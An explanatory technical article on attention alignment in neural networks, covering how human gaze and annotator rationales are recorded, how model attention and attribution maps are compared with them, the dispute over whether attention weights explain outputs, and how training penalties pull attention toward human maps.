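# Training models to look where people look, and learning explanations that teach

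## What attention alignment and teaching explanations try to achieve

A neural network that classifies images or text depends on some parts of its input more than on others, and those parts are often not the ones a person would use. Two lines of research start from this fact. *Attention alignment* uses records of human attention, such as eye tracking, mouse clicks or words that people have marked, to change which parts of the input the network depends on. The other leaves the network unchanged and looks for explanations that teach a student, human or machine, to better predict what the network will do with new inputs.

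In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from two sources, PadChest and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the first version of the data, sick and healthy patients came equally from both sources. In the second, 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training set came from PadChest, and the test set reversed the pattern. The network trained on the first version reached an AUC of 0.93 on its test images, and the one trained on the second reached only 0.70. (AUC is the chance that a network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The second network had partly learned to recognise where an image came from, and its output depended more on the patient's shoulder than the first network's did.

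A network can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained one to identify the hospital system behind each image. It was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from the two largest of three systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the network did not need the token, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

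This becomes a diagnostic problem when disease rates differ between hospitals. About 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, against 1 per cent of those from the NIH, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the first two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from the third.

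A *shortcut* is a feature of this kind, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Shortcuts usually become apparent under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model meets later. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024) describes more examples from early COVID-19 classifiers. Some had learned to detect children, and another had learned to detect whether the patient was lying down.

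A radiologist who checks for an enlarged heart looks at the heart, so the natural remedy is to record where radiologists look and penalise the network in training when it depends on other regions. The results of Zech and colleagues suggest a limit to this. If most regions of an X-ray carry traces of the hospital where it was taken, a network can depend on the right region and still use the wrong feature there.

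### Attention weights

A network has no gaze, so anyone who wants to train where it "looks" needs a number to stand for that. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models and many image models, the obvious candidate is the attention weight. A transformer represents each part of its input (a word fragment, or *token*, or a patch of an image) as a list of numbers, a vector. To update one part, it computes a *query* vector $q$ from that part, and a *key* vector $k_i$ and a *value* vector $v_i$ from every part $i$. The better the query matches a key, the larger the weight on that part:

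$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the key vectors. The operation on the right, the *softmax*, turns any set of match scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then uses these weights to sum the value vectors, $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, and passes the result on.

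Each layer does this in several parallel units called *heads*, each with its own queries and keys. A transformer can have hundreds or even thousands of heads (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022, *Learning to Scaffold*), so somebody has to decide which ones to display or how to combine them. The choice makes a large difference. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked a small language model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. As the model listed the kicker's three distances, one head in layer 19 put high weight on exactly those numbers in the report, while a head in layer 6 put its weight on seemingly unrelated text.

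By the later layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from surrounding words, so a high attention weight on that position is not quite a high weight on the word itself.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or saliency map, starts from the output instead. It gives each pixel, region or word a score for how much it affected the output $f(x)$. Viviano and colleagues used three common methods. The *input gradient* is the simplest:

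$$g_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

It measures how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in pixel $i$. A network that is already certain may hardly respond to small changes at all, even in pixels that made it certain. *Integrated gradients* deal with this by starting from a blank image $x'$, fading in the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way:

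$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

*Occlusion* needs no gradients. One blanks out a region $r$ and records the change in the output:

$$o_r = \left|f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } r})\right|$$

Viviano and colleagues applied occlusion to each square of a 15-by-15 grid. Occlusion is easy to interpret but slow, because each region requires another run of the network. The occluded images are also unlike anything in the training data.

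Attention weights and attribution maps can disagree about the same output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ranked the words in a text by attention weight and by gradient, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Scores from leaving out one word at a time agreed better with the gradients than with the attention weights on nearly every dataset. This does not make gradients the correct answer, and Jain and Wallace did not treat them as such. Attribution methods also disagree with each other. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), cites a comparison of attention and five attribution methods that found only slight agreement.

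### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to humans, or more specifically, how well it agrees with the reasons they would give themselves. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output, and it comes in degrees. *Reliability* is instead a quality of the model. A reliable model behaves correctly, keeps doing so when the data change, and does not depend on shortcuts.

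None of the three guarantees another. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained text classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised any attention weight on pronouns and similar words. The weight moved to other words, but the classifiers still used the pronouns, and people who saw the attention maps thought the classifiers were unbiased. The table lists this case with three others, and the second is constructed.

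| Case | Plausible explanation? | Faithful explanation? | Reliable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map of a classifier that uses pronouns, after training to keep weight off them (Bibal and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Occlusion map that marks the metal token, for an X-ray network that depends on the token | No | Yes | No |
| Average over all attention heads, with most weight on an arbitrary word, for a language model that answers correctly (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, if it is also right about other texts |
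| Attribution map of a pneumonia network after training with radiologists' markings: AUC under a shift rose from 0.20 to 0.68, but the map matched the markings no better (Viviano and colleagues) | No | Unknown | More than before |

A model's resemblance to people is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) compared the gradient maps of several language models with how long readers looked at each word. The model whose maps best matched the readers classified the texts less accurately than two others.

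The first row of the table, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg say it may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on the explanation, because it gives people confidence in a process that did not take place. Attention alignment risks producing such explanations because it uses human judgement as its target.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

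Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights are faithful. Jain and Wallace argued that if they were, changing the weights should change the output. They took trained text classifiers and replaced the weights while holding everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep the output within 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights fell on the word "waste" and the replacements on "was", but the predicted score was the same, so the two sets of weights can't both show the reason for it.

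One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few telltale words identified the positive cases and changing the attention weights did change the output. Attention also agreed much better with gradients in simple networks that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arose because other networks mix information between words before the attention step.

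Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the replacement test. Jain and Wallace had swapped the weights one text at a time after training, without producing a network that would compute such weights itself. An average film review has 179 tokens, all feeding into a single number, so many weightings unsurprisingly give the same total. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the demand for a unique explanation, since attention may provide *an* explanation without being *the* explanation.

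Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments gave mixed evidence on whether attention weights explain a network's output. On two news datasets, equal weights for every word worked almost as well as learned ones, so those datasets could not settle the question. They also succeeded in training complete networks to copy the original outputs with very different attention weights. On film reviews, such a network was as accurate as the original. But when they imposed its weights on a simpler classifier that treats each word in isolation, the classifier scored 0.70 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), against 0.91 with the original weights and 0.86 with equal ones. The original weights do contain information about which words matter for the task, but Wiegreffe and Pinter left room for doubt about whether the network's output depended on those words for that reason.

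The exchange established only that an attention map on its own is not evidence of what determined an output, and that how informative it is varies with the network and the task. For example, Bibal and colleagues report that altering the attention weights does little harm when a network classifies a single text but considerable harm when it translates or compares two texts. They also found no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

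The early studies mostly dealt with older types of classifiers, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the matter as contested. For language models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of 2,000 texts, measured the effect on the model's output, and used the results to learn how much weight to give each attention head. The weighted combination predicted the effect of removals in new texts about as well as methods that have to repeat the removals every time. A plain average of the heads was quite inaccurate for one of the models. Attention therefore does contain information about which parts of a text affect the output, but removal tests are needed to find out which heads carry it.

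In attention alignment, a penalty that pulls attention weights towards a human map will change the weights, but the output may still depend on the same features as before. Bibal and colleagues recommend training on human attention to make attention explanatory, and several studies in their review also report that it improves performance. The pronoun experiment in the same review is a reason to require more evidence than a closer match to the human map.

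### Explanation as teaching

In the second line of research, Fernandes and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation is to help a student predict the outputs of the model being explained, called the *teacher*. The student, usually a smaller network or one with less training data, learns from the teacher's outputs and explanations of them. It then predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations. The share it gets right is called *simulability*, and an explanation is good if it raises that share.

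In education, this kind of help is called *scaffolding*, support that a teacher adds while a student is learning. Fernandes and colleagues borrowed the term from research on pedagogy and trained the *explainer*, the procedure that produces the explanations, so that students learn more from them. They left the teacher unchanged because they wanted to explain its behaviour, not improve it.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists several purposes of human explanation, including letting the listener learn something for future decisions and letting the listener correct the explainer. Teaching explanations serve the first purpose. Attention alignment is closer to the second, since a map shows that the network depends on the shoulder and the radiologist's gaze provides the correction.

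Attention alignment should make the X-ray network stop depending on the hospital, which can be tested by checking whether it works at a new one. A teaching explanation should instead show the student that the network depends on the hospital, because a student who looks only at the heart will fail to predict the network's mistakes. This would be the right explanation of the network even if a radiologist found it absurd, but it would not make the network any safer.

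## Recording human attention and comparing a model with it

The target for attention alignment is the *human attention map*, which scores each part of an input by how much attention people paid to it. Researchers obtain these scores in several ways, which measure slightly different things. For example, an eye tracker records where people look, while the words an annotator underlines show what they would give as their reason.

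### Ways of recording attention

A laboratory eye tracker films the eyes with infrared light and works out where on the screen they point, often a thousand times a second. This is the most direct method, but it is slow because every participant has to come to the laboratory. For *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (2021), Rong, Xu and colleagues tracked the eyes of 25 people as they told similar bird species apart in 11,788 photographs. Five people saw each photograph for three seconds, for a total of about 49 hours of viewing, not counting the time spent setting up the tracker and studying example birds.

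The basic unit of gaze data is the *fixation*, a brief pause of the eye on one spot. Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2026), in *AVAtt*, recorded 121,426 fixations on 283 paintings, with a median length of about a third of a second. Some of the places where people pause have little to do with any task. In these recordings, 63 per cent of fixations fell in the central half of the screen area, partly because the paintings were in the middle of the screen. Faces took up 5 per cent of the paintings that contained them but drew 20 per cent of the fixations.

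Gaze recordings can also miss the information people used to reach an answer. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often recognise a kind of scene at a glance, before they move their eyes. They may then search places where an object could be but is not. It would be a mistake to read a fixation on an empty table as the reason for their answer, because it is a record of that search.

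Webcam software estimates gaze from ordinary video, so people can take part cheaply from home. It is typically off by a few degrees of visual angle, compared with less than one degree for a good laboratory tracker (one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). That accuracy may be enough to tell which person in a photograph someone is looking at, but not which word in a paragraph.

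Other methods record mouse movements instead of eye movements. For SALICON, a dataset from 2015, people viewed photographs that were blurred except around the cursor, so they had to move the mouse to see details, much as they would move their eyes. Because this method needs no eye tracker, SALICON grew to 20,000 images, compared with 1,003 in the eye-tracking dataset MIT1003. However, the hand is slower than the eye, so the method misses quick glances. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, call SALICON an eye-movement dataset, though strictly it contains mouse movements. Its participants also looked around freely, with no question to answer.

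For VQA-HAT, Das and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred image with a question about it and had them sharpen the regions they needed by rubbing them with the mouse. The resulting maps are closer to a record of the information people need for a particular answer, but they still include some searching, and people may never uncover a small object that the blur hides. Das and colleagues also tried different versions of the task. According to Müller and colleagues, the maps that most helped new participants answer the questions came from people who saw only the blurred image but already knew the answer.

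In ClickMe, an online game by Linsley and colleagues (2019), players click on parts of an image to reveal them to a partner that has to recognise the object. Voluntary play produced nearly half a million maps of the parts players think are most useful for recognition. Players know the label and want to win, so they have little reason to click on the background, even where it would help.

For text, researchers usually ask annotators to mark words. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the passages of a film review that supported its positive or negative label, called *rationales*. The ERASER benchmark (2020) collects rationales for seven language tasks, and HateXplain contains them for hateful posts. Annotators need no equipment and can mark words while they label, though this takes extra time. The marks record what people believe their reasons are, and they may be wrong.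 Annotators also differ in how much they mark, and some stop as soon as they have enough to justify the label.

Judgements of this kind can be expensive. In one experiment in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), nine people each received two dollars for rating how recognisable 144 small patches of an image were. That is 18 dollars per image, and at that rate a dataset of a million images would cost 18 million dollars.

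### From fixations to a map

An eye tracker produces a list of coordinates, which a program first has to divide into fixations and the fast jumps between them, called *saccades*. The common velocity-threshold method computes how fast the eye moves from one sample to the next and counts the slow stretches as fixations.

Next comes cleaning. Müller and colleagues removed fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, which mostly serve to find one's way around a scene. They also removed the first fixation of every trial, because it began on a mark that participants had to look at before the image appeared. Each remaining fixation then becomes a soft blob, and the blobs add up to a map:

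$$H(p) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k d_k \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-p_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the position of fixation $k$, $d_k$ is its duration, $\sigma$ is the width of the blob, and dividing by $Z$ makes the map sum to one. The blob stands for the small area that a person sees sharply, so its width on the screen should depend on how far away the screen is. Kerkouri and colleagues set $\sigma$ to one degree, which is about 36 pixels for their viewers, who sat 57 centimetres from a screen with 3.6 pixels per millimetre. Yang and colleagues used half a degree, so their maps are sharper.

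Weighting fixations by duration is optional. Rong and colleagues did it, while Kerkouri and colleagues counted every fixation equally. Weighting makes sense if a longer look means a more important region, but people also look longer at things that confuse them. Researchers also have to decide whether someone who looks around for longer should count for more than someone who answers quickly. Müller and colleagues tried both and found no noteworthy difference.

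Researchers compare the map with a vision transformer by adding up the map's values within each patch of the image, often on a 14-by-14 grid. For text, Wu and colleagues divided the time a reader spent on each word by the time spent on the whole sentence, then averaged the results over readers.

### Measuring agreement

Let $h_i$ be the human map's value for part $i$ of the input and $m_i$ the model's, with each map summing to one. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two sets of values rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* treats both maps as probabilities and is zero only if they are identical:

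$$KL(h, m) = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

The other three common measures use the fixations themselves, at positions $x_1$ to $x_N$. *Normalised scanpath saliency* (NSS) is the average height of the model's map at the fixations, in standard deviations $s$ above the map's mean $\mu$:

$$NSS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{m(x_n)-\mu}{s}$$

*AUC* here compares points instead of patients: it is the chance that the model's map has a higher value at a fixated point than at a random one, with ties counting half. *Bits per fixation* measures how much better the map predicts each fixation than some baseline map $b$ does:

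$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log_2\frac{m(x_n)}{b(x_n)}$$

Suppose an image has four patches, and that six of ten fixations land on the first, three on the second, one on the third and none on the fourth. Without smoothing, the human map is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). A uniform model map puts 0.25 on each patch, so the divergence is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.25} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.525 + 0.055 - 0.092 \approx 0.49 \text{ nats}$$

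A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The empty fourth patch adds nothing. The table compares this uniform map, the baseline for bits per fixation, with two others.

| Measure | Uniform (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | Broad (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Narrow (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | undefined | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| NSS | undefined | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
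| KL(human, model), nats | 0.49 | 0.17 | infinite |
| Bits per fixation | 0 | 0.45 | minus infinity |

The narrow map is the best of the three by correlation and NSS, but its KL divergence is infinite, the worst possible score, because it assigns zero probability to a patch that received one fixation. In practice, researchers add a tiny constant to every value, which makes the penalty large but finite. The order of the maps in the formula also matters. KL(model, human) would be infinite even for the uniform map, because that map puts weight on a patch that nobody looked at. Cleaning the fixation data can change the score too. If the single fixation on the third patch had been too short to count, the human map would be (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0), and the uniform map's divergence would rise from 0.49 to 0.75.

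The same conflict appears in real data. Kerkouri and colleagues used one viewer's map to predict where others would look, and compared it with a plain blob in the middle of the painting. The viewer's map did better on correlation (0.55 against 0.46) and NSS (1.08 against 0.72) but far worse on KL divergence (4.2 against 0.6), since one person doesn't look at much of a painting.

The blob also reached an AUC of 0.70 without using any information about what the painting showed, because people tend to look at the middle of an image. *Shuffled AUC* corrects for this tendency by drawing the comparison points from where people looked in other images. On that measure the blob scored 0.50, the same as chance. A high published AUC can therefore reflect little more than the tendency to look at the middle.

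### The human ceiling

People do not look at exactly the same places, so no model can score perfectly. Researchers usually estimate a realistic maximum by splitting the viewers into two random halves and testing how well one half's map predicts the other's. For the paintings, the correlation between halves was 0.81. The best model that Kerkouri and colleagues tested, UNISAL, was trained on human gaze on other images and reached 0.70, or 86 per cent of that maximum. A map of where people looked in all the other paintings reached 61 per cent of the maximum.

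The ceiling is only an estimate, and models sometimes exceed it. On KL divergence, where lower is better, an older model that marks regions unlike their surroundings scored 0.52, slightly better than the other half of the viewers at 0.55. This is probably because half a group still gives a patchy map, and gaps worsen the KL score. More viewers help up to a point, but with six viewers per painting, correlation and NSS had already reached 95 per cent of their values with nine.

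Percentages of a ceiling are also hard to compare between studies, because studies define the ceiling differently. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) defined it as the average correlation between pairs of individual viewers, which was only 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in another. A model could reach 89 per cent of the 0.27 ceiling with a correlation of 0.24. Individuals are noisier than groups, so 89 per cent of this ceiling is easier to reach than 89 per cent of a split-half ceiling.

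### Language models and readers

Comparisons of language models with readers have given mixed results, as Wu and colleagues describe. Sood and colleagues (2020) found that transformers' attention differed clearly from people's fixations. Bensemann and colleagues (2022) and *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Eberle, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) later found strong correlations between the two. Wu and colleagues trace the conflict to how the researchers handled the attention weights. Sood and colleagues took the largest values from the last layer, while Bensemann and colleagues averaged the weights in the first. Later layers tend to spread their weights almost evenly, so their attention is less like that of readers, who linger on certain words.

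Wu and colleagues avoided the choice of layer by using gradients, and gave the models the same tasks as the readers: rating film reviews, and identifying relations between people or things in Wikipedia sentences. They ran each model in three states. For BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, the correlations in its smaller version were:

| State of the model | Film reviews | Relations |
|---|---|---|
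| Random weights, no training | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| General training on text | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Further training on the task | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Most of the resemblance comes from general training, and learning the task adds a little. An untrained network scored 0.24 even though it had learned nothing about films or language, so some agreement can arise without learning. Word length may explain part of it. Readers spend more time on long words, and long words also tended to get high scores from the models, because models split them into several pieces and Wu and colleagues added up the gradients of the pieces. The 0.61 is the agreement with an average over all readers, and agreement with individual readers averaged only 0.41.

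For *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 49 people as they read questions about images and then answered them, and compared their attention with that of five question-answering models. Earlier studies had compared attention only on the image. In every model, a closer match to human attention on the words of the question was correlated with better answers. This does not show that the match caused the better answers, because an easy question might produce both.

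### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Where a vision transformer attends depends heavily on how it was trained. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 of them on the same photographs. They trained half to predict labels and half with DINO, a method that trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. None of the models saw gaze data.

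Yamamoto and colleagues then showed the networks a 77-second video of people, frame by frame, and treated the peak of each attention head's map as its gaze. They measured how far each head's gaze path was from a typical viewer's. The best heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to the typical viewer as ordinary adults were, while the best heads of the networks trained on labels were much further away.

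In the layers that matched people best, the DINO heads fell into three groups. About a sixth concentrated on faces, almost two thirds covered whole figures, and the rest covered the background. Only the first group resembled human gaze, but 92 per cent of its viewing time was on faces, compared with 65 per cent for adults. When two boys in the video talked to each other, viewers looked back and forth between them, but these heads stayed mostly on one boy. The networks processed each frame separately and could not detect movement.

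Yamamoto and colleagues picked the heads that matched people best, so this result applies to a few heads and not to everything the network uses. It also held mainly for films with human actors. The match was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, found that the attention of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer from Google, favours large objects, unlike people's. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) notes that DINO's attention heads can mark several regions at once, while a model trained on fixations gives smoother maps with a single peak. In a survey of 84 image classifiers, the more accurate recent ones matched people less well.

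Christian and colleagues trained four small vision-language models to caption images and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. Some participants described the scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. Each model generated text with either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that writes word by word from a running memory. The models with an LSTM reached 81 to 89 per cent of the ceiling, while those with a transformer reached 47 to 74 per cent, even using the best-matching attention head from each.

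This seems to favour the older design, but its attention was almost uniform, spread over about 195 of 196 patches, whereas people's fixations covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. The measure was a rank correlation, which depends only on how the patches rank, so tiny differences in an almost flat map can produce a high score.

When people described the scene, a simple baseline map of where they had looked in the other photographs reached 94 per cent of the ceiling, more than any of the four models. In the other task, an outline of the people in the photograph reached 98 per cent. Christian and colleagues therefore removed the effect of the centre statistically. In the description task, the best LSTM model fell from 89 to 54 per cent. Molmo, a much larger public model, fell only from 94 to 89, so its match depended far more on the content of each image than the LSTM model's did.

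Researchers can also ask a chat model where people would look. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) did this with GPT-4o and other models, all of which beat chance. Gemini Pro did best on three of the four measures, and GPT-4o did best on the fourth, KL divergence. Such an answer cannot replace an attribution map, because it predicts where people look and doesn't show which regions the model itself depends on when it answers a different question about the image.

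### How the elicitation method changes the answer

Müller and colleagues tested how much the method of collecting the human map matters. They showed 25 people the same 60 images three times. The first time, people only had to say what kind of scene it was while a tracker recorded their eyes. The second time, they deliberately looked at the parts that mattered most for their decision, and the third time, they outlined the relevant area with a mouse. The model was a standard image classifier, and its attribution map came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that marks broad regions.

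The classifier's maps had an average correlation of 0.54 with the drawings but only 0.28 with spontaneous gaze and 0.29 with deliberate gaze. The classifier would therefore seem to resemble people fairly well to a researcher who used drawings, but not to one who used an eye tracker. Among the human maps, the correlation was 0.73 between the two kinds of gaze but only 0.39 between spontaneous gaze and the drawings.

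Müller and colleagues also compared the top 5 per cent of each map, and the results depended on the kind of image. For pictures of a lighthouse or a windmill, the classifier's top region shared 53 per cent of its area with that of the drawings and 40 per cent with that of spontaneous gaze. For deserts and wheat fields, it shared 6 per cent with the drawings and 13 per cent with gaze. Correlations over whole maps showed no such difference between kinds of image. Some people had outlined all the sand in a desert and others an arbitrary patch, so drawings are a poor choice where no particular object defines the answer. Gaze is more consistent for those images.

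Langlois and colleagues found an even wider range among six tasks. Maps from three eye-tracking tasks correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.86, but at only 0.14 to 0.17 with maps from a test of how people remember a dot's position on the image. The attribution method explained 36 per cent of the variation in how well networks matched people, the network's design 25 per cent, and its training data under 2 per cent. AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that later networks easily outperform, matched people best.

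Instructions change gaze even when the equipment stays the same. When Yang and colleagues asked people to explain an image's label, they concentrated on fewer features than when they looked around freely. Yet among the people giving explanations, two computer vision specialists judged that those who looked more widely wrote better ones. Yang and colleagues used the gaze of this group for their dataset. Models' predictions can also change with the task to some extent. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the predictions of Google's Gemma for a search task correlated at 0.70 with the fixations of people searching, but at 0.16 with those of people looking freely. Part of the higher correlation may only reflect Gemma's ability to find the object.

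For training, a human map needs to mark features that help with the task more than it needs to resemble the model's map. Rong and colleagues tested this with their bird photographs. They kept only the 5 per cent of pixels that a map scored highest, blanked out the rest, and trained a new classifier on what was left. It identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly with the human maps, but only around 70 per cent with a trained classifier's own attribution maps. The original classifier, which saw whole images, reached 86 per cent. The advantage of the human maps was much smaller when averaged over larger shares of the pixels. Still, the participants knew nothing about birds beyond the examples they had just compared, and the places they looked at contained more useful details than the places the attribution maps scored highest.

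## Training attention weights on gaze and marked words

The most direct way to align a model's attention with people's is to add a penalty to its training. A network normally learns by reducing a task loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Attention alignment adds a second term for the distance between the attention weights $\alpha$ and the human attention map $h$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(h, \alpha)$$

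Here $D$ is a measure of distance, such as the KL divergence, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts relative to the task. Only training requires the human maps, so the trained model runs on ordinary inputs, with no eye tracker or annotator.

### How the penalty changes the weights

Training changes the attention weights through the match scores $s_i = q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m}$ that go into the softmax. The logarithm of a weight is $\ln \alpha_i = s_i - \ln\sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the human map sums to one, so the KL divergence becomes

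$$KL(h, \alpha) = \sum_i h_i \ln h_i - \sum_i h_i s_i + \ln\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The first sum does not depend on the model. Differentiating the rest with respect to one score $s_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial KL}{\partial s_k} = -h_k + \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \alpha_k - h_k$$

The gradient is the model's weight minus the human weight. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so scores rise where the human weight is larger than the model's and fall where it is smaller. The table shows this calculation for the earlier example of an image with four patches, with equal starting weights and one step of size 1.

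| Patch | Human map | Model's weight | Gradient | Score after the step | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.19 |

The step reduces the divergence from 0.49 to 0.31 nats. The fourth patch gets the strongest downward push, even though it adds nothing to the divergence, because the weights sum to one and the first patch can gain weight only if other patches lose it.

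The task loss has its own gradient $g_k$ on each score. If training could set every score freely, it would settle where the two gradients cancel out:

$$\alpha_k = h_k - \frac{g_k}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the task loss still pulls a score upwards at that point, with $g_k = -0.1$. The model's attention weight then ends up 0.1 above the human one with a penalty weight of 1, and 0.01 above with a penalty weight of 10. A large penalty weight therefore keeps the model's attention close to the human map even where the task loss pulls away from it, whether or not the map is right.

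The penalty also acts directly on only the queries and keys, which determine the attention scores, and not on the value vectors that the network then sums. This is one reason why matched weights may leave a shortcut in place.

### Squared error or KL divergence

Squared error, $\sum_i (\alpha_i - h_i)^2$, is the main alternative to the KL divergence. Its gradient is

$$2\alpha_k\Big[(\alpha_k - h_k) - \sum_i \alpha_i(\alpha_i - h_i)\Big]$$

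The factor $\alpha_k$ at the front makes a large difference when the model gives almost no weight to something that people looked at. Suppose the model puts a weight of 0.01 on the first patch and 0.33 on each of the others. The KL gradient on the first score is −0.59, but the squared-error gradient is only about −0.016, so KL corrects the omission much faster. However, squared error can never exceed 2, so a few badly marked examples cannot dominate the training.

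Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found that squared error worked better than KL. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared their method with an adapted version of an earlier one by Pruthi and colleagues, which applies KL to the average of all attention heads. The adapted method raised accuracy on the main test set by 0.22 percentage points and their own raised it by 0.40, but the two did equally well on texts from another dataset. The methods also trained different sets of heads, so the distance measure may not be the only reason for the gap.

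The order of the maps in the KL formula also matters here. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained vision-language models on first-person video with KL(model, human), which mainly penalizes weight where people did not look. In the four-patch example, a model that put all its weight on the first patch would have a KL(model, human) of only 0.51, although it misses two patches that together received 40 per cent of the fixations. KL(human, model) would be infinite. Pani and Yang's order suits a gaze map that covers everything relevant, but it is risky if the map is too narrow.

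### Layers, heads and the penalty weight

Text classifiers such as BERT add a special token to the input and compute their answer from its final vector, so the penalty usually applies to the attention from this token to the words. Stacey and colleagues got the best results by applying it to the last layer. After testing each of that layer's 12 heads separately, they found that training the best three worked better than training all 12. Heads can have different functions, and penalizing all of them pushes them towards the same function.

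Other evidence suggests that the choice of layer and head hardly matters. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to detect hate speech, using words that annotators had marked. They compared layers 6 to 11 and all 12 heads of layer 8, and neither choice made much difference to accuracy or to how closely attention matched the marked words. They settled on a single head, which leaves the model's other 143 heads unconstrained.

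Researchers usually choose the penalty weight by trying several values. Stacey and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 1.8 and chose 1.0 for BERT, while Eilertsen and colleagues chose 10 and Pani and Yang chose 100. These numbers are not comparable. For example, Stacey and colleagues summed the squared errors over all words, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues averaged them. For a 30-word post, a weight of 10 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.33 on the sum.

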